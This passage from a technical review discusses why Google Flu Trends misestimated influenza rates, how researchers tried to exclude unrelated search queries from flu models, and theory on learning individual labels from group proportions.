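| Symptom of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| Specific flu symptom | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
| Name for flu | "influenza a" | under 1% | 3% |

Queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2% of the original model's volume. Most of the rest concerned conditions that people also get without flu, mainly in winter. Lazer told Live Science, in *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, that words like "coughs" or "fever" may look related to flu but can signal other seasonal diseases.

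When Cook and colleagues rebuilt the estimates from single queries, those from "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC's rates closely through the pandemic. "Symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had tracked flu just as well before 2009, but their pandemic estimates were much too low, especially in the autumn. This is good evidence that part of the model's earlier success depended on a link between flu and other chest illnesses that did not hold for the new strain.

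It does not explain the whole underestimate. Estimates from all but one type of query were too low, so people seem to have searched less about illness in general than the number of doctor visits suggests. Cook and colleagues mention that people may use different words when they are ill in summer. They also cite evidence that people went to the doctor for milder symptoms than usual in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would raise the CDC's rates without a matching rise in searches.

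The 2009 failure therefore supports a weaker form of the "winter detector" description than the basketball example suggests. Pneumonia is a real complication of flu, so searches for it are not an unrelated indicator like fuel sales, but its usual ratio to flu changed. The critique presents the missed wave as a failure of Google's attempt to remove peculiar terms, but the model contained no such terms by Google's own classification.

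Google launched the updated model on 24 September 2009. It added the CDC's rates from the end of March to mid-September 2009 to the original training data, so the labels included a summer outbreak for the first time. Google also allowed less common queries. The new model used about 160 queries, compared with about 40 in the original, but they made up only a quarter of the search volume of the original set. The two versions shared 11 queries. As the table shows, the new model relied far more on symptoms of flu itself.

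The updated model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's rates for the spring and summer, but the model had been trained on those weeks. The autumn wave was a fairer test because most of it came after the model's launch. For that wave, the correlation was 0.99 and the typical error was less than a third of the old model's. Local estimates were less accurate. Olson and colleagues found that the updated model put New York City's autumn peak three weeks too early.

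Labels from one summer had apparently removed much of the model's dependence on winter illnesses. The selection method was almost the same, so the improvement came mainly from data in which flu and winter no longer coincided, along with a wider choice of queries.

### Two years of high estimates

The updated model later erred in the other direction. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, its estimates were above the CDC's rates in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The largest error was in the week starting 13 January 2013, when Google estimated that 10.56% of visits were for influenza-like illness and the CDC reported 4.52%.

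The critique also compared Google's estimates with forecasts that used no search data. One of these predicted the current rate from the time of year and CDC figures at least two weeks old. Its average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google. A model that combined Google's estimates with the CDC figures had an error of 0.23. One week's error in Google's estimates also helped to predict the next week's, which Granger and Newbold had treated as a sign that an equation is wrong. The size of the errors depended on the time of year.

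These comparisons were somewhat harsh. The CDC revises its weekly rates as late reports arrive, and critics mostly used the final figures, which aren't available at the time. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, compared Google's estimates with the CDC's first published figures instead. Even without 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures, but its estimates arrived at least a week earlier. The 2012–13 season was an outlier, with a mean squared error of 5.8, compared with at most 0.55 in each of the other five seasons.

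### Media attention, search changes and missing updates

Google blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) proposed that the coverage had led worried people to search for flu terms. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this risk four years earlier. Google had also seen it happen on a small scale in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries and searches for it immediately increased. Google kept the query list secret to avoid this effect. The system had a detector for sudden spikes, but Google had designed it for bursts of three to seven days, and it did not catch interest that stayed high for an entire season.

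Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found this explanation weak in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up to their critique. The chart Google offered as evidence appeared to cover news volume only from 2010, so it omitted the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic, when coverage was probably at least as heavy and the 2009 model's estimates were fairly good. They also pointed out that measuring errors in percentage points hides the problems of the previous winter, because there was less flu that year. Google's estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, which news coverage in 2013 cannot have caused.

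*The Parable of Google Flu* favors the explanation that changes to Google's search engine caused the model's errors. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms. Someone who typed "fever" might then search for flu, which would increase $Q$ even if no more people were ill. The paper reports that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the model's errors.

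The dates of the changes only partly match the errors. The June 2011 change came shortly before the long run of high estimates began. The February 2012 change came after the large error of that January, so it could have contributed only to later errors. The critics did not know which queries the model used, so they had to look for matching searches with a public Google tool that covered national data. Their evidence fits a change in the search engine but does not rule out a change in what people wanted to know.

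A third explanation is that Google did not update the model each year. Copeland and colleagues write that this was because the 2009 version had continued to perform well. They calculated that if they had retrained the same model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the week of the largest error would have been 8.21% instead of 10.56%. Over the five worst weeks they list, retraining would have removed a little under half of the total overestimate.

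More frequent correction works better. Kandula and Shaman fitted a second model that predicted each week's rate from Google's estimates and the CDC's rates for the previous three weeks. This cut the mean squared error by 80% in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that constantly re-estimates the relationship between Google's figures and flu. Its errors were 16% to 53% smaller than those of a model using past flu levels alone, so the searches still added useful information.

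Regular recalibration could therefore have prevented most of the damage, but we can learn little from its success about what went wrong. If estimates have been double the true rate for a month, halving them helps equally whether the cause was the news, the search engine or a badly chosen query.

In August 2013, Google reduced the influence of searches made during heavy news coverage and changed how it fitted the model. In the 2013–14 season, the new estimates were still above the CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether the new version captured flu better or just gave lower numbers. Google revised the model again in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

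### Searches for other illnesses

None of these three explanations involves unrelated terms. Outsiders could not check whether such terms contributed, because they could not look inside the model. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), whose team included members of Google's flu project, had access to the original search data. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, they rebuilt the Flu Trends method and trained it before each season on data from all earlier seasons. They measured each query's influence by removing it and seeing how much the estimate changed.

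The rebuilt model was least accurate in the 2011–12 season, when its average error was 33% of the true rate. Over 21 weeks of large overestimates, 24.5% of the signal came from the query "rsv", which stands for respiratory syncytial virus, another virus that spreads mostly in winter. The only clearly flu-related query with much influence, "flu symptoms", supplied 17.5%. The other three queries in the top five were for a cough medicine, symptoms of pneumonia, and upper respiratory infection. A different method of choosing and weighting queries, which gave no weight to any of these five, had an average error of 10% that season.

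This is the most direct evidence that searches about something other than flu pushed the estimates up. But "rsv" is a borderline case, because the CDC's rate is based on symptoms, not laboratory results, and a child with RSV can have the same fever and cough as a child with flu. The query is therefore somewhat related to the label, though much less to flu itself, which the label was supposed to track.

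The rebuilt model also differed from the one Google ran. It used 66 queries in 2011–12, while the live model used about 160, and its errors occurred in different years. In 2012–13, when the live model's estimates were more than double the CDC's at the peak, the rebuilt model's average error was 9.5%. So the "rsv" result shows how the method could go wrong and makes a similar problem in the live model in 2011–12 plausible, but does not prove there was one.

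There is no comparable evidence that unrelated search terms caused the much larger error of January 2013. The critics found that the searches tracking the live model's errors were about treating flu and telling it apart from a cold, and Google's explanation also involved flu searches. Removing every query about basketball, or even pneumonia, from the model would not have prevented errors caused by healthy people looking up flu.

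## Removing unrelated search terms from flu models

Unrelated searches were probably not the main cause of Google's errors, but a model that relies on them can still fail when flu arrives in summer. Researchers have tried several ways to exclude such searches, and most reduced the error. However, they tested these methods mainly in ordinary winters, when unrelated searches do little harm and can even help.

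### Ranking queries by what the season leaves unexplained

Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*, started with Google Correlate, a public tool that returned the 100 search queries whose volume best matched a series supplied by the user. They uploaded the CDC's flu rates from June 2004 to March 2009, which cover five winters and end just before the swine flu pandemic. Only 21 of the 100 queries were about flu. About 30 were about baseball's spring training, and others were about spring break, wrestling or the snow goose.

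To separate flu-related queries from unrelated ones, Hansen and colleagues averaged the flu rate for each calendar week over the five seasons and subtracted this average from the actual rates. They then ranked the 100 queries by their correlation with the remainder. Searches for spring training peak at about the same time every year, so they cannot follow a flu season that comes early or is unusually severe. The new ranking put 19 of the 21 flu-related queries in the top 21, and all of them in the top 23.

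The method depends on a good estimate of the norm. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the weekly averages with a smooth yearly wave and a trend, the ranking was no better than Google Correlate's. A smooth wave doesn't fit the sharp winter peak, so part of the ordinary seasonal pattern probably stayed in the remainder, where searches for spring training could match it.

They tested each ranking on data from April 2009 to July 2015, refitting each model every week to the previous 104 weeks of data. Some models used only searches, while *autoregressive* models also used past flu rates. The table gives the root mean squared error, with the number of queries in brackets.

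| Ranking of queries | Searches only | With past 52 weeks of flu | With past 3 weeks of flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with flu rates (Google Correlate) | 0.413 (33) | 0.309 (68) | 0.312 (46) |
| Match with the smooth seasonal wave | 0.398 (97) | 0.280 (5) | 0.280 (11) |
| Match with departures from the weekly norm | 0.390 (79) | 0.309 (49) | 0.310 (47) |
| No queries | – | 0.348 | 0.333 |

Among models that used only searches, ranking by departures from the norm gave the lowest error, though by a small margin. The best such model could draw on 79 queries, 58 of which were unrelated to flu. The ranking had separated flu-related from unrelated queries almost perfectly, but the chosen cut-off still included most of the unrelated ones.

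In the autoregressive models, the lowest error came instead from choosing queries that matched the ordinary season. It was about 9% lower than the error from queries that matched departures from the season. Two of the five queries in the first of these models were unrelated to flu, as were seven of the eleven in the second. Hansen and colleagues seem to have chosen the number of queries that gave the lowest error on the test data, so the errors reported for all models with queries are probably a little too low.

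### Why an unrelated query can improve a forecast

A query unrelated to flu can forecast the flu rate better than a query about flu. Suppose the flu rate is a seasonal norm plus a departure with variance $D$. One query, about spring training, reproduces the norm exactly but contains no information about the departure, so its forecast has a mean squared error of $D$. Another query is about flu and follows the actual rate, but with independent noise of variance $N$, because people also search out of curiosity or fear. Its forecast has a mean squared error of $N$, so the unrelated query is more accurate whenever $D < N$.

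A model can also combine the flu query with the norm. The best combination is the norm plus a fraction $w = D/(D+N)$ of the gap between the flu query and the norm. If $D = 0.1$ and $N = 0.2$ in ordinary seasons, then $w = 1/3$. Now suppose the model keeps these weights in an unusual season with $D = 1$.

| Mean squared error | Ordinary season | Unusual season |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-training query | 0.10 | 1.00 |
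| Flu query | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both, with $w = 1/3$ | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Combining the flu query with the spring-training query gives the lowest error in ordinary seasons, so a learner that minimises error on past rates correctly gives weight to the spring-training query. With the same weights, the model captures only a third of the outbreak in the unusual season, and its error is more than twice that of the flu query alone.

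Adding past flu rates to a model can make the unrelated query look even more useful. Last week's rate already captures the current level of flu, including most of any departure from the usual seasonal level. Much of what remains to be predicted is whether flu usually rises or falls at that time of year, and a search term that follows the calendar tracks this with little noise.

Hansen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they say it needs further work. They suggest that flu stayed close to its seasonal pattern in their data, and they expect models with seasonal queries to do much worse if it strays further. But flu strayed very far from that pattern in the 2009 pandemic, which was part of their test period, and the seasonal queries still had the lowest error overall. Weekly refitting and recent flu rates may have kept the models accurate during the pandemic, or low errors in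 several ordinary winters may have outweighed high errors in 2009. Errors reported separately for 2009 would help to decide between these explanations, but the published figures cover the whole period.

### Weekly refitting and a new list of queries

Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, do report results for the 2009 outbreak separately. ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", predicts the flu rate from the past 52 weekly rates and the volumes of 100 queries. With $y_t$ for the rate and $x_{t,i}$ for the volume of query $i$, both on transformed scales, its estimate is

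$$\hat y_t=\mu+\sum_{k=1}^{52}a_k\,y_{t-k}+\sum_{i=1}^{100}b_i\,x_{t,i}$$

ARGO chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_k|a_k|+\sum_i|b_i|\Big)$$

over the latest 104 weeks, and repeats this every week. There are 153 coefficients and only 104 labels, so without the second term the problem would be underdetermined. That term is a prior in favour of few and small coefficients. It sets many of them to exactly zero, and ARGO used 14 of the 100 queries in an average week. It has no information about what the queries mean.

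Yang and colleagues compared ARGO with a naive forecast that repeats the previous week's rate. From March 2009 to July 2015, ARGO's root mean squared error was 61% of the naive forecast's. In the 2009 outbreak it was 64%, compared with 81% for a model that used only the previous three weeks of flu rates, so search data helped even in a very unusual season. A model that added Google's estimates to those three weeks of rates had a slightly lower error, 58%, but Google may have fitted its estimates to the same outbreak.

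ARGO's estimate was too low when the outbreak began, in the week ending 2 May 2009, because past flu rates pulled it towards the usual level for spring. The error was corrected a week later, when the model gave more weight to searches. In the 2012–13 season, ARGO missed the timing of the peak by one week, while Google's model missed it by about four.

ARGO's query list also changed after the pandemic. Yang and colleagues first used the 100 queries that Google Correlate returned for flu rates up to March 2009. These included "college basketball standings", "march vacation" and "aloha ski", though ARGO often gave such terms no weight. In May 2010 they repeated the search with data from the pandemic included, and the unrelated terms disappeared. The updated version of Google's model had improved in much the same way. Flu spread outside winter during the pandemic, so winter-related queries that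 had matched flu rates in earlier years no longer did.

The new list of queries may have mattered more than re-ranking the old list. Hansen and colleagues tested a close equivalent of ARGO that used 100 queries and the past 52 weeks of flu data, but kept the pre-pandemic queries throughout. This model had an error of 0.310, and their best model had an error of 0.280. ARGO's error is about 0.21 on the same scale. The two tests seem comparable because a model that uses the past three weeks of flu data and no searches has an error of 0.333 in both.

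Other differences could explain part of the gap. The two teams transformed their data differently and started from different lists. About 18 of the 100 queries on the first ARGO list are plainly unrelated to flu, compared with 79 on Hansen and colleagues' first list. Both lists came from Google Correlate with data up to the end of March 2009, but one series began in January 2004 and the other in June. If the start date caused the difference, the share of unrelated queries depends heavily on small changes in the labels.

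Refitting on two years of data also has a drawback. By 2012 the 104-week window no longer included the pandemic, so ARGO was again fitting its weights to ordinary winters. Only the query list, which Yang and colleagues left unchanged after 2010, still reflected the outbreak.

### Filtering queries by meaning

People can tell without looking at flu rates that spring training has nothing to do with flu. In *Enhancing Feature Selection Using Word Embeddings*, Lampos, Zou and Cox (2017) tried to give a model this kind of prior knowledge automatically. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They computed the vectors from 215 million British tweets, whose informal language they expected to resemble that of searches. They then represented each search query by the average of its words'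 vectors.

They then described the topic of flu infection with a few words. The positive examples were "#flu", "fever", "flu", "flu medicine", "gp" (a family doctor) and "hospital". The negative examples were "ebola", "wikipedia" and "bieber", the last because "Bieber fever" refers to enthusiasm for a pop star. The score of a query $Q$ was

$$S(Q)=\frac{\sum_i \cos(e_Q,e_{P_i})}{\sum_j \cos(e_Q,e_{N_j})+0.001}$$

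where $e_Q$ is the query's vector and $e_{P_i}$ and $e_{N_j}$ are the vectors of the positive and negative examples. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, here rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Lampos and colleagues applied the filter to 35,572 queries and weekly flu rates in England. For each of three flu seasons, from 2012–13 to 2014–15, they trained on all the earlier weeks and then predicted that season. The table shows the best result for each filter with a linear model. Errors are in cases per 100,000 people, and query counts are averages over the three seasons.

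| Filter | Queries left | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35,572 | 4.44 |
| Meaning only | 303 | 3.01 |
| Correlation with flu rates only | 165 | 2.14 |
| Correlation and meaning | 168 | 1.88 |

Selecting queries by meaning was useful, but selecting them by correlation worked better. In a linear model, adding a meaning filter to the correlation filter reduced the error by 12%, which was not statistically significant. In a nonlinear model, it reduced the error from 2.20 to 1.57, a significant reduction of 28.7%. These are the best results from several thresholds. In the linear model, the meaning filter helped most when the correlation threshold was low. When Lampos and colleagues kept only queries with a correlation above 0.5, adding the meaning filter slightly increased the error.

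The filter removed some strange predictors. One was "heating oil", a real case similar to the example town's fuel forecast. Its weight in the 2012–13 model was about a fifth of the largest positive weight. Another was a query about a celebrity, which accounted for nearly half of the estimate in one week of that season. The filter also removed some queries that mention flu but were probably searches for general information, such as "flu season" and "flu vaccine nhs".

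Lampos and colleagues also found that the description of the topic could be approximate, as long as it was about flu. Two other sets of words for flu infection gave errors of 1.86 and 1.79. Words for health in general gave an error of 2.24, slightly higher than with correlation alone, and words for stomach illness gave 5.22, higher than with no filter.

All three test seasons were regular winter seasons, and the training data for each already included the 2009 pandemic. So the results show that the filter can improve an ordinary forecast, but not how much it would help in the next unusual outbreak.

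### Penalising doubtful queries

Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, kept every query instead of filtering some out, but made it harder for doubtful ones to get large weights in the model. They rated how doubtful a query was by its *deceptiveness*, the fraction of its estimate that comes from coincidental relationships.

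Ordinary ridge regression discourages large coefficients by adding a penalty on their squares. The generalized version gives each query its own penalty and minimises

$$\sum_t\Big(y_t-\beta_0-\sum_i\beta_i x_{t,i}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i\kappa_i\beta_i^2$$

where $y_t$ is the flu rate in week $t$, $x_{t,i}$ is the volume of query $i$, $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Ordinary ridge regression has $\kappa_i=1$ for every query. Priedhorsky and colleagues instead set $\kappa_i$ to the query's estimated deceptiveness $g_i$, or to $g_i^2$ or $g_i^4$.

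The effect is easiest to see with two queries whose volumes are identical in the training data. Every split of the weight between them fits equally well, so the penalty alone decides, and it is smallest when

$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}=\frac{\kappa_2}{\kappa_1}$$

Ordinary ridge regression gives the two queries equal weights. If their estimated deceptiveness is 0.05 and 0.95, the first query gets 19 times the weight of the second with $\kappa_i=g_i$, and 361 times with $\kappa_i=g_i^2$. Swapping the two estimates by mistake gives the deceptive query the larger weight by the same factor, which can be worse than using no prior.

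Deceptiveness can't be observed directly in real searches, so Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. They took the article "Influenza" and the 572 articles it linked to, one of which was "George W. Bush". For each linked article, they counted how many levels of Wikipedia's category tree they had to climb from "Influenza" to find a category the two articles shared. They converted these distances, which ranged from 1 to 7, to deceptiveness values from 0.05 to 0.95. They then turned the article titles into search queries, 457 of which had enough search volume to use. Hansen's *Web data mining for public health purposes* (2017) also took queries from reference sources instead of choosing them by correlation, and used them to predict vaccination and antimicrobial drug use.

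Priedhorsky and colleagues fitted their models to one to three US flu seasons up to 2013–14 and tested them on the next two without refitting. To find out how accurate the prior had to be, they replaced 0%, 5%, 15%, 40% or 100% of each query's deceptiveness value with that of a randomly chosen query. The new penalties usually gave lower errors than ordinary ridge regression when the values were accurate. The advantage shrank as they added noise, and with very noisy values the errors were higher than with no prior. Squaring the deceptiveness generally worked better than using it directly, but raising it to the fourth power often did worse than ordinary ridge regression.

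With real searches, the fitted curves differed only subtly. The prior also did little to improve predictions of whether flu would rise or fall from one week to the next. But with the prior, automatically generated queries matched or beat search topics that the team had selected by hand and used without it.

The gains were larger in a simulation with 500 artificial inputs, whose deceptiveness was known exactly. Some of these inputs followed flu during training and then changed, for example because a yearly cycle stopped or media interest surged. The simulation is closer to the failure that a prior should prevent, but it is also an easier test, because nobody knows exactly how deceptive real searches are.

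A prior based on meaning also offers little protection when people who are not ill search for flu. In their introduction, Priedhorsky and colleagues fitted five simple models to searches about being contagious, such as "flu contagious". All five followed flu well for three seasons and then greatly overestimated the next two peaks. Any sensible measure of meaning would place "flu contagious" close to flu, so the prior is unlikely to remove it, though it can remove heating oil and spring training.

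### Language-model embeddings of two million searches

Mulc and Steele (2024), in *Compressing Search with Language Models*, hardly selected queries at all. They used about two million different searches related to colds and flu. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turned each search $s$ into a vector of 512 numbers, $LM(s)$. They then added up the vectors for each period $t$, weighted by the number of times $v_{s,t}$ that people made each search:

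$$\gamma_t=\sum_s v_{s,t}\,LM(s)$$

A second network, trained on data from 2019 to 2022, estimated the national flu rate from the total number of searches and this sum, rescaled to a fixed length. Similar searches have similar vectors, so the network treats a misspelt query much like the correct one. It also has hundreds of inputs instead of millions. The embeddings do not show which searches come from ill people, so the network has to infer that from the totals. The only explicit filter for relevance is the initial restriction to colds and flu.

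In the 2022–23 season, the estimates differed from the CDC's rates by 5.5% on average. A standard neural network tested on the same season had an error of 7.3%. This is a better comparison than the one Mulc and Steele make with Google Flu Trends, whose errors of 9.5% to 33.1% come from seasons between 2008 and 2013. The training years included the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have helped by disturbing the usual link between season, illness and searches, but one test season is not enough to tell.

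Estimates were less accurate for individual states than for the whole country, and a good match with national totals did not guarantee a good match with the totals of smaller groups. A version trained on national rates had an error of 12% for the country but 55% for individual states. A version trained on state rates had an error of 32% for the states.

Mulc and Steele also ran the trained model on single searches to see which ones it associated with flu. Its highest-scoring terms appear to include "flu cdc recommendations" and the misspelt "flu vactination", which healthy people have at least as much reason to look up as ill people. The training criterion used only totals, so it could not penalise a wrong score for a single search.

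A language model could also classify each search directly as related to flu or not, which would be a more capable version of Lampos and colleagues' word filter. It would presumably remove "heating oil" but probably keep "flu contagious". A season like 2009, or a winter of heavy news coverage, would test this filter better than another ordinary winter.

### Labelling individual messages

Someone who is ill and someone who has just read the news can use the same words. A short search gives little sign of which person wrote it, but a longer message often does. Culotta (2010), in *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, used more than 500 million tweets from September 2009 to May 2010. He fitted the share of tweets containing certain words to the CDC's rates for 20 weeks, using the same kind of equation as Google, and tested the resulting model on the next 16 weeks.

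The share of tweets containing "flu" had a correlation of 0.84 with the CDC's rates in the test weeks. Excluding tweets that mentioned swine flu or H1N1 raised this to 0.91. A further filter excluded tweets with the words "shot", "vaccine" or "season", or with a web link, which often leads to a news story. It removed about a third of the remaining tweets but raised the test correlation by only 0.01, and it lowered the training correlation by 0.02. The phrase "flu shot" by itself had a correlation above 0.90.

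Excluding the terms improved the correlation little, if at all. Culotta concluded that he had to test for false alarms explicitly, because an ordinary test penalises misleading terms only if something happens to make them spike.

He also labelled 206 tweets by hand according to whether they reported symptoms, and trained a classifier on them. This added labels for individual tweets to a model that otherwise had only weekly totals. The classifier was right about 84% of the time, a modest result given that 78% of the 206 tweets did report symptoms. Filtering tweets with it made almost no difference to the correlation in the real test weeks.

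Culotta then simulated a news event by adding between 1,000 and 100,000 misleading tweets, sampled from news services and similar sources, to four of the last five weeks. Without the classifier, the mean squared error over the five weeks was 0.077. Weighting each tweet by its probability of reporting symptoms reduced this to 0.035, and discarding every tweet with a probability below one half reduced it to 0.023.

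The filter failed on the largest burst. When Culotta added 100,000 tweets, roughly nine times the average weekly number containing "flu", every version of the model estimated an outbreak that had not happened.

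## Known group proportions, wrong individual labels

A flu forecast only has to get the weekly share right, but the health office in the example town wants to use the same totals to learn a rule that identifies which residents are ill. Theorists have proved that a learner can find such a rule from totals alone under certain conditions. Bags based on calendar periods tend to violate those conditions, and a rule can then match every total without being useful for identifying who is ill.

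### A guarantee about totals

Yu and colleagues call the standard approach *empirical proportion risk minimization*. The learner starts with a family $H$ of rules, each of which labels every instance 1 or 0, and picks

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in H}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m} L\Big(\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}h(x_{k,i}),\;p_k\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of bags, $r$ is the number of instances in each, $p_k$ is the reported share in bag $k$, and $L$ measures the gap between two shares, for example by their absolute difference. This is proportion matching with definite labels instead of probabilities.

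They first asked how many bags the learner needs before a good match on the training bags carries over to new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error on new bags exceeds the average error on the training bags by at most $\epsilon$ if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{64}{\epsilon^2}\Big(2d\,\ln\frac{12r}{\epsilon}+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)$$

The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the family, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of instances that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "ill if the temperature is above $t$" have $d=1$, because none of them labels the cooler of two people ill and the warmer one healthy.

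The bound depends on bag size only through a logarithm. For the temperature rules, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it requires about 119,000 bags of 10 people or 178,000 bags of 1,000, so making the bags a hundred times larger raises the requirement by only half. The health office could never collect that many bags, since 178,000 weeks is more than 3,000 years, but bounds like this cover the worst case and learners usually need far less data. A more serious problem is that the proof treats the bags as independent draws from one source, which consecutive weeks of a single winter are not.

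Even where it applies, the bound covers only shares, not individual labels.

### Nearly pure bags and half-positive bags

One way to limit the errors on individuals is to use bags in which nearly everyone has the same label. Suppose 5% of a bag is ill and a rule also labels exactly 5% of it ill. The rule can miss at most that 5%, and it must then label an equal number of healthy people ill, so it is wrong about at most 10% of the bag. In general, if a fraction $\eta$ of the bag has the less common label and the rule's share is off by at most $\epsilon$, the rule is right about at least

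$$1-2\eta-\epsilon$$

of the instances. Yu and colleagues show that nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions.

This guarantee is weak for flu. In the week when 5% of people are ill, a rule that labels 5% of people ill could miss every patient and still satisfy the bound, while labelling everyone healthy would be right for 95% of people. Purity helps much more when some bags are nearly all positive and others nearly all negative. If one mail folder is 95% spam and another of the same size is 5% spam, any rule that matches both shares labels at least 90% of the messages correctly. Giving every message the same label would be right for only half of them.

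At $\eta=1/2$ the guarantee falls to zero. This is why the rule "ill if no fever", which reverses every label, could match the proportion of positives in each half-positive week in the example town and still be wrong about everyone.

Reversing every label would turn a share of 30% ill into 70%, so a single week with 30% ill would rule out a complete reversal. A partial reversal can still match the share. In a bag of 100 people with 30 ill, a rule could label 30 healthy people ill and everyone else healthy, which would match the share but mislabel 60 people. The rule could also match a different share the next week if it again mislabeled as many healthy people as ill people.

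### Giving everyone the group's rate

A rule that outputs probabilities can match every total without distinguishing between people in the same week. In a week when 30% of the town is ill, it can give every resident a probability of 0.3. The average is then 0.3, so the squared error for that week is zero. The correct labels also have zero error, so the training criterion doesn't favor them over the uniform probabilities.

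*On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (Fish and Reyzin, 2020) describes a trivial solution for a single bag, such as one opinion poll. A rule that answers "yes" for each voter with probability equal to the polled "yes" share will predict the overall vote well if the sample is large enough. Because this rule isn't a realistic model of how people vote, Fish and Reyzin exclude it by requiring the learner to choose from a specified family of rules.

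With several bags, the rule also has to distinguish records from different bags. A date in the record is enough, and the temperature or the week's fuel sales may work almost as well. The resulting probabilities are correct, and they are the best available if the records contain no further information about illness, but they don't help a clinic decide whom to test.

Some methods end up close to this solution by design. A natural idea is to train a classifier to guess which bag an instance came from and then pass on the shares of the likely bags. Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions*, show how badly this can go. Suppose fever marks the ill exactly, and the office has equal numbers of records from a week with 40% ill and a week with 50% ill. A person with a fever came from the first week with probability 4/9, so the method gives that person a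 probability of illness of

$$\tfrac49\times0.4+\tfrac59\times0.5\approx 0.456$$

Someone without a fever gets 0.445. Fever is a perfect test for illness, but the method finds almost no difference between people with and without it. The method assumes that once we know the week, a record adds no information about illness, but the office hopes that it does.

### Random bags and a perfect rule

Matching totals works far better when chance alone decides who is in which bag. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, assume that all instances are independent draws from one population. Let $\beta$ be the fraction of individuals that a rule gets wrong, $q$ the fraction it labels ill in the whole population, and $p$ the true fraction. For bags of $k$ people, the expected squared error on the share is

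$$\frac{\beta}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,(q-p)^2$$

If the rule has the right overall share, the second term vanishes. The remaining term is proportional to the error on individuals, because false positives and false negatives in random bags cancel only by chance. The cough rule in the example town matched four weeks perfectly because exactly five people coughed each week. With random bags of 100 and the same 40% error rate, its share would typically be off by $\sqrt{0.4/100}$, or about 6 percentage points, so a few weeks of data would be enough to show that the rule is wrong.

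In bags of a million the typical gap is only 0.06 points, which disappears if the laboratory rounds to whole percentages. Yu and colleagues had found the same dependence in their calculations for random bags. When a rule usually matches the shares to within $\epsilon$, its possible error on individuals grows roughly in proportion to the bag size and to the square of $\epsilon$. Large bags therefore don't hurt the prediction of totals, but learning individual labels from them requires very precise totals.

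Li and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. If the family contains a perfect rule, a learner that matches as many bags as possible exactly will get at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of individuals wrong once the number of bags is of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\log k\,\log(1/\epsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

apart from some technical conditions. Part of the proof is a parity argument. If a rule disagrees with the truth about an odd number of people in a bag, its count cannot be right, since an odd number of errors can't split into equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. A rule with many errors will therefore fail on many bags. The only other candidate is a rule that is wrong about nearly everybody, and it matches only the bags that are almost exactly half positive. In random bags of 12, with half the population ill, that happens less than a quarter of the time.

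The guarantee assumes that the learner can find the best-matching rule, which may be much harder than learning from individual labels. Suppose the rule has the form "ill if the record shows any of these attributes", and the learner has to work out the list. This is easy with individual labels, because the learner can start with every attribute and strike out any that a healthy person has. If it knows only the share of each group that is ill, it can't strike out attributes this way, because it does not know that any particular person is healthy. Fish and Reyzin prove that such rules are hard to learn from proportions, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

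The same seems true of more common models. Li and colleagues cite two papers by Saket (2021 and 2022) on rules that add up weighted features and compare the sum with a cut-off. Finding a perfect rule of this kind from proportions is NP-hard even when one exists, so researchers know no efficient general method and don't expect one.

Practical programs therefore improve a rule step by step until they cannot improve it further, so the result may depend on the starting point. Yu and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a classifier on census records. Its test error varied more between runs when the bags were fewer and larger, which they attributed to the program reaching worse solutions.

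### When no rule is perfect

If no rule in the family is perfect, matching the totals can lead the learner to choose the worse of two rules, even with random bags and unlimited data. The following example adapts one from Li and colleagues to a medical setting. A third of a clinic's patients have a fever, and all of these are ill. The other two thirds have only a cough, and half of those are ill, so two thirds of all patients are ill. Suppose the learner can choose only between "ill if fever" and "ill if cough only".

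The fever rule misses the ill patients who cough, so it is wrong about one patient in three. The cough rule misses everyone with a fever and mislabels half of those who cough, so it is wrong about two in three. But the cough rule labels two thirds of patients ill, which is the right share. In bags of 100, its expected squared error on the share is 0.007, compared with 0.113 for the fever rule, so a learner that matches shares will choose the cough rule.

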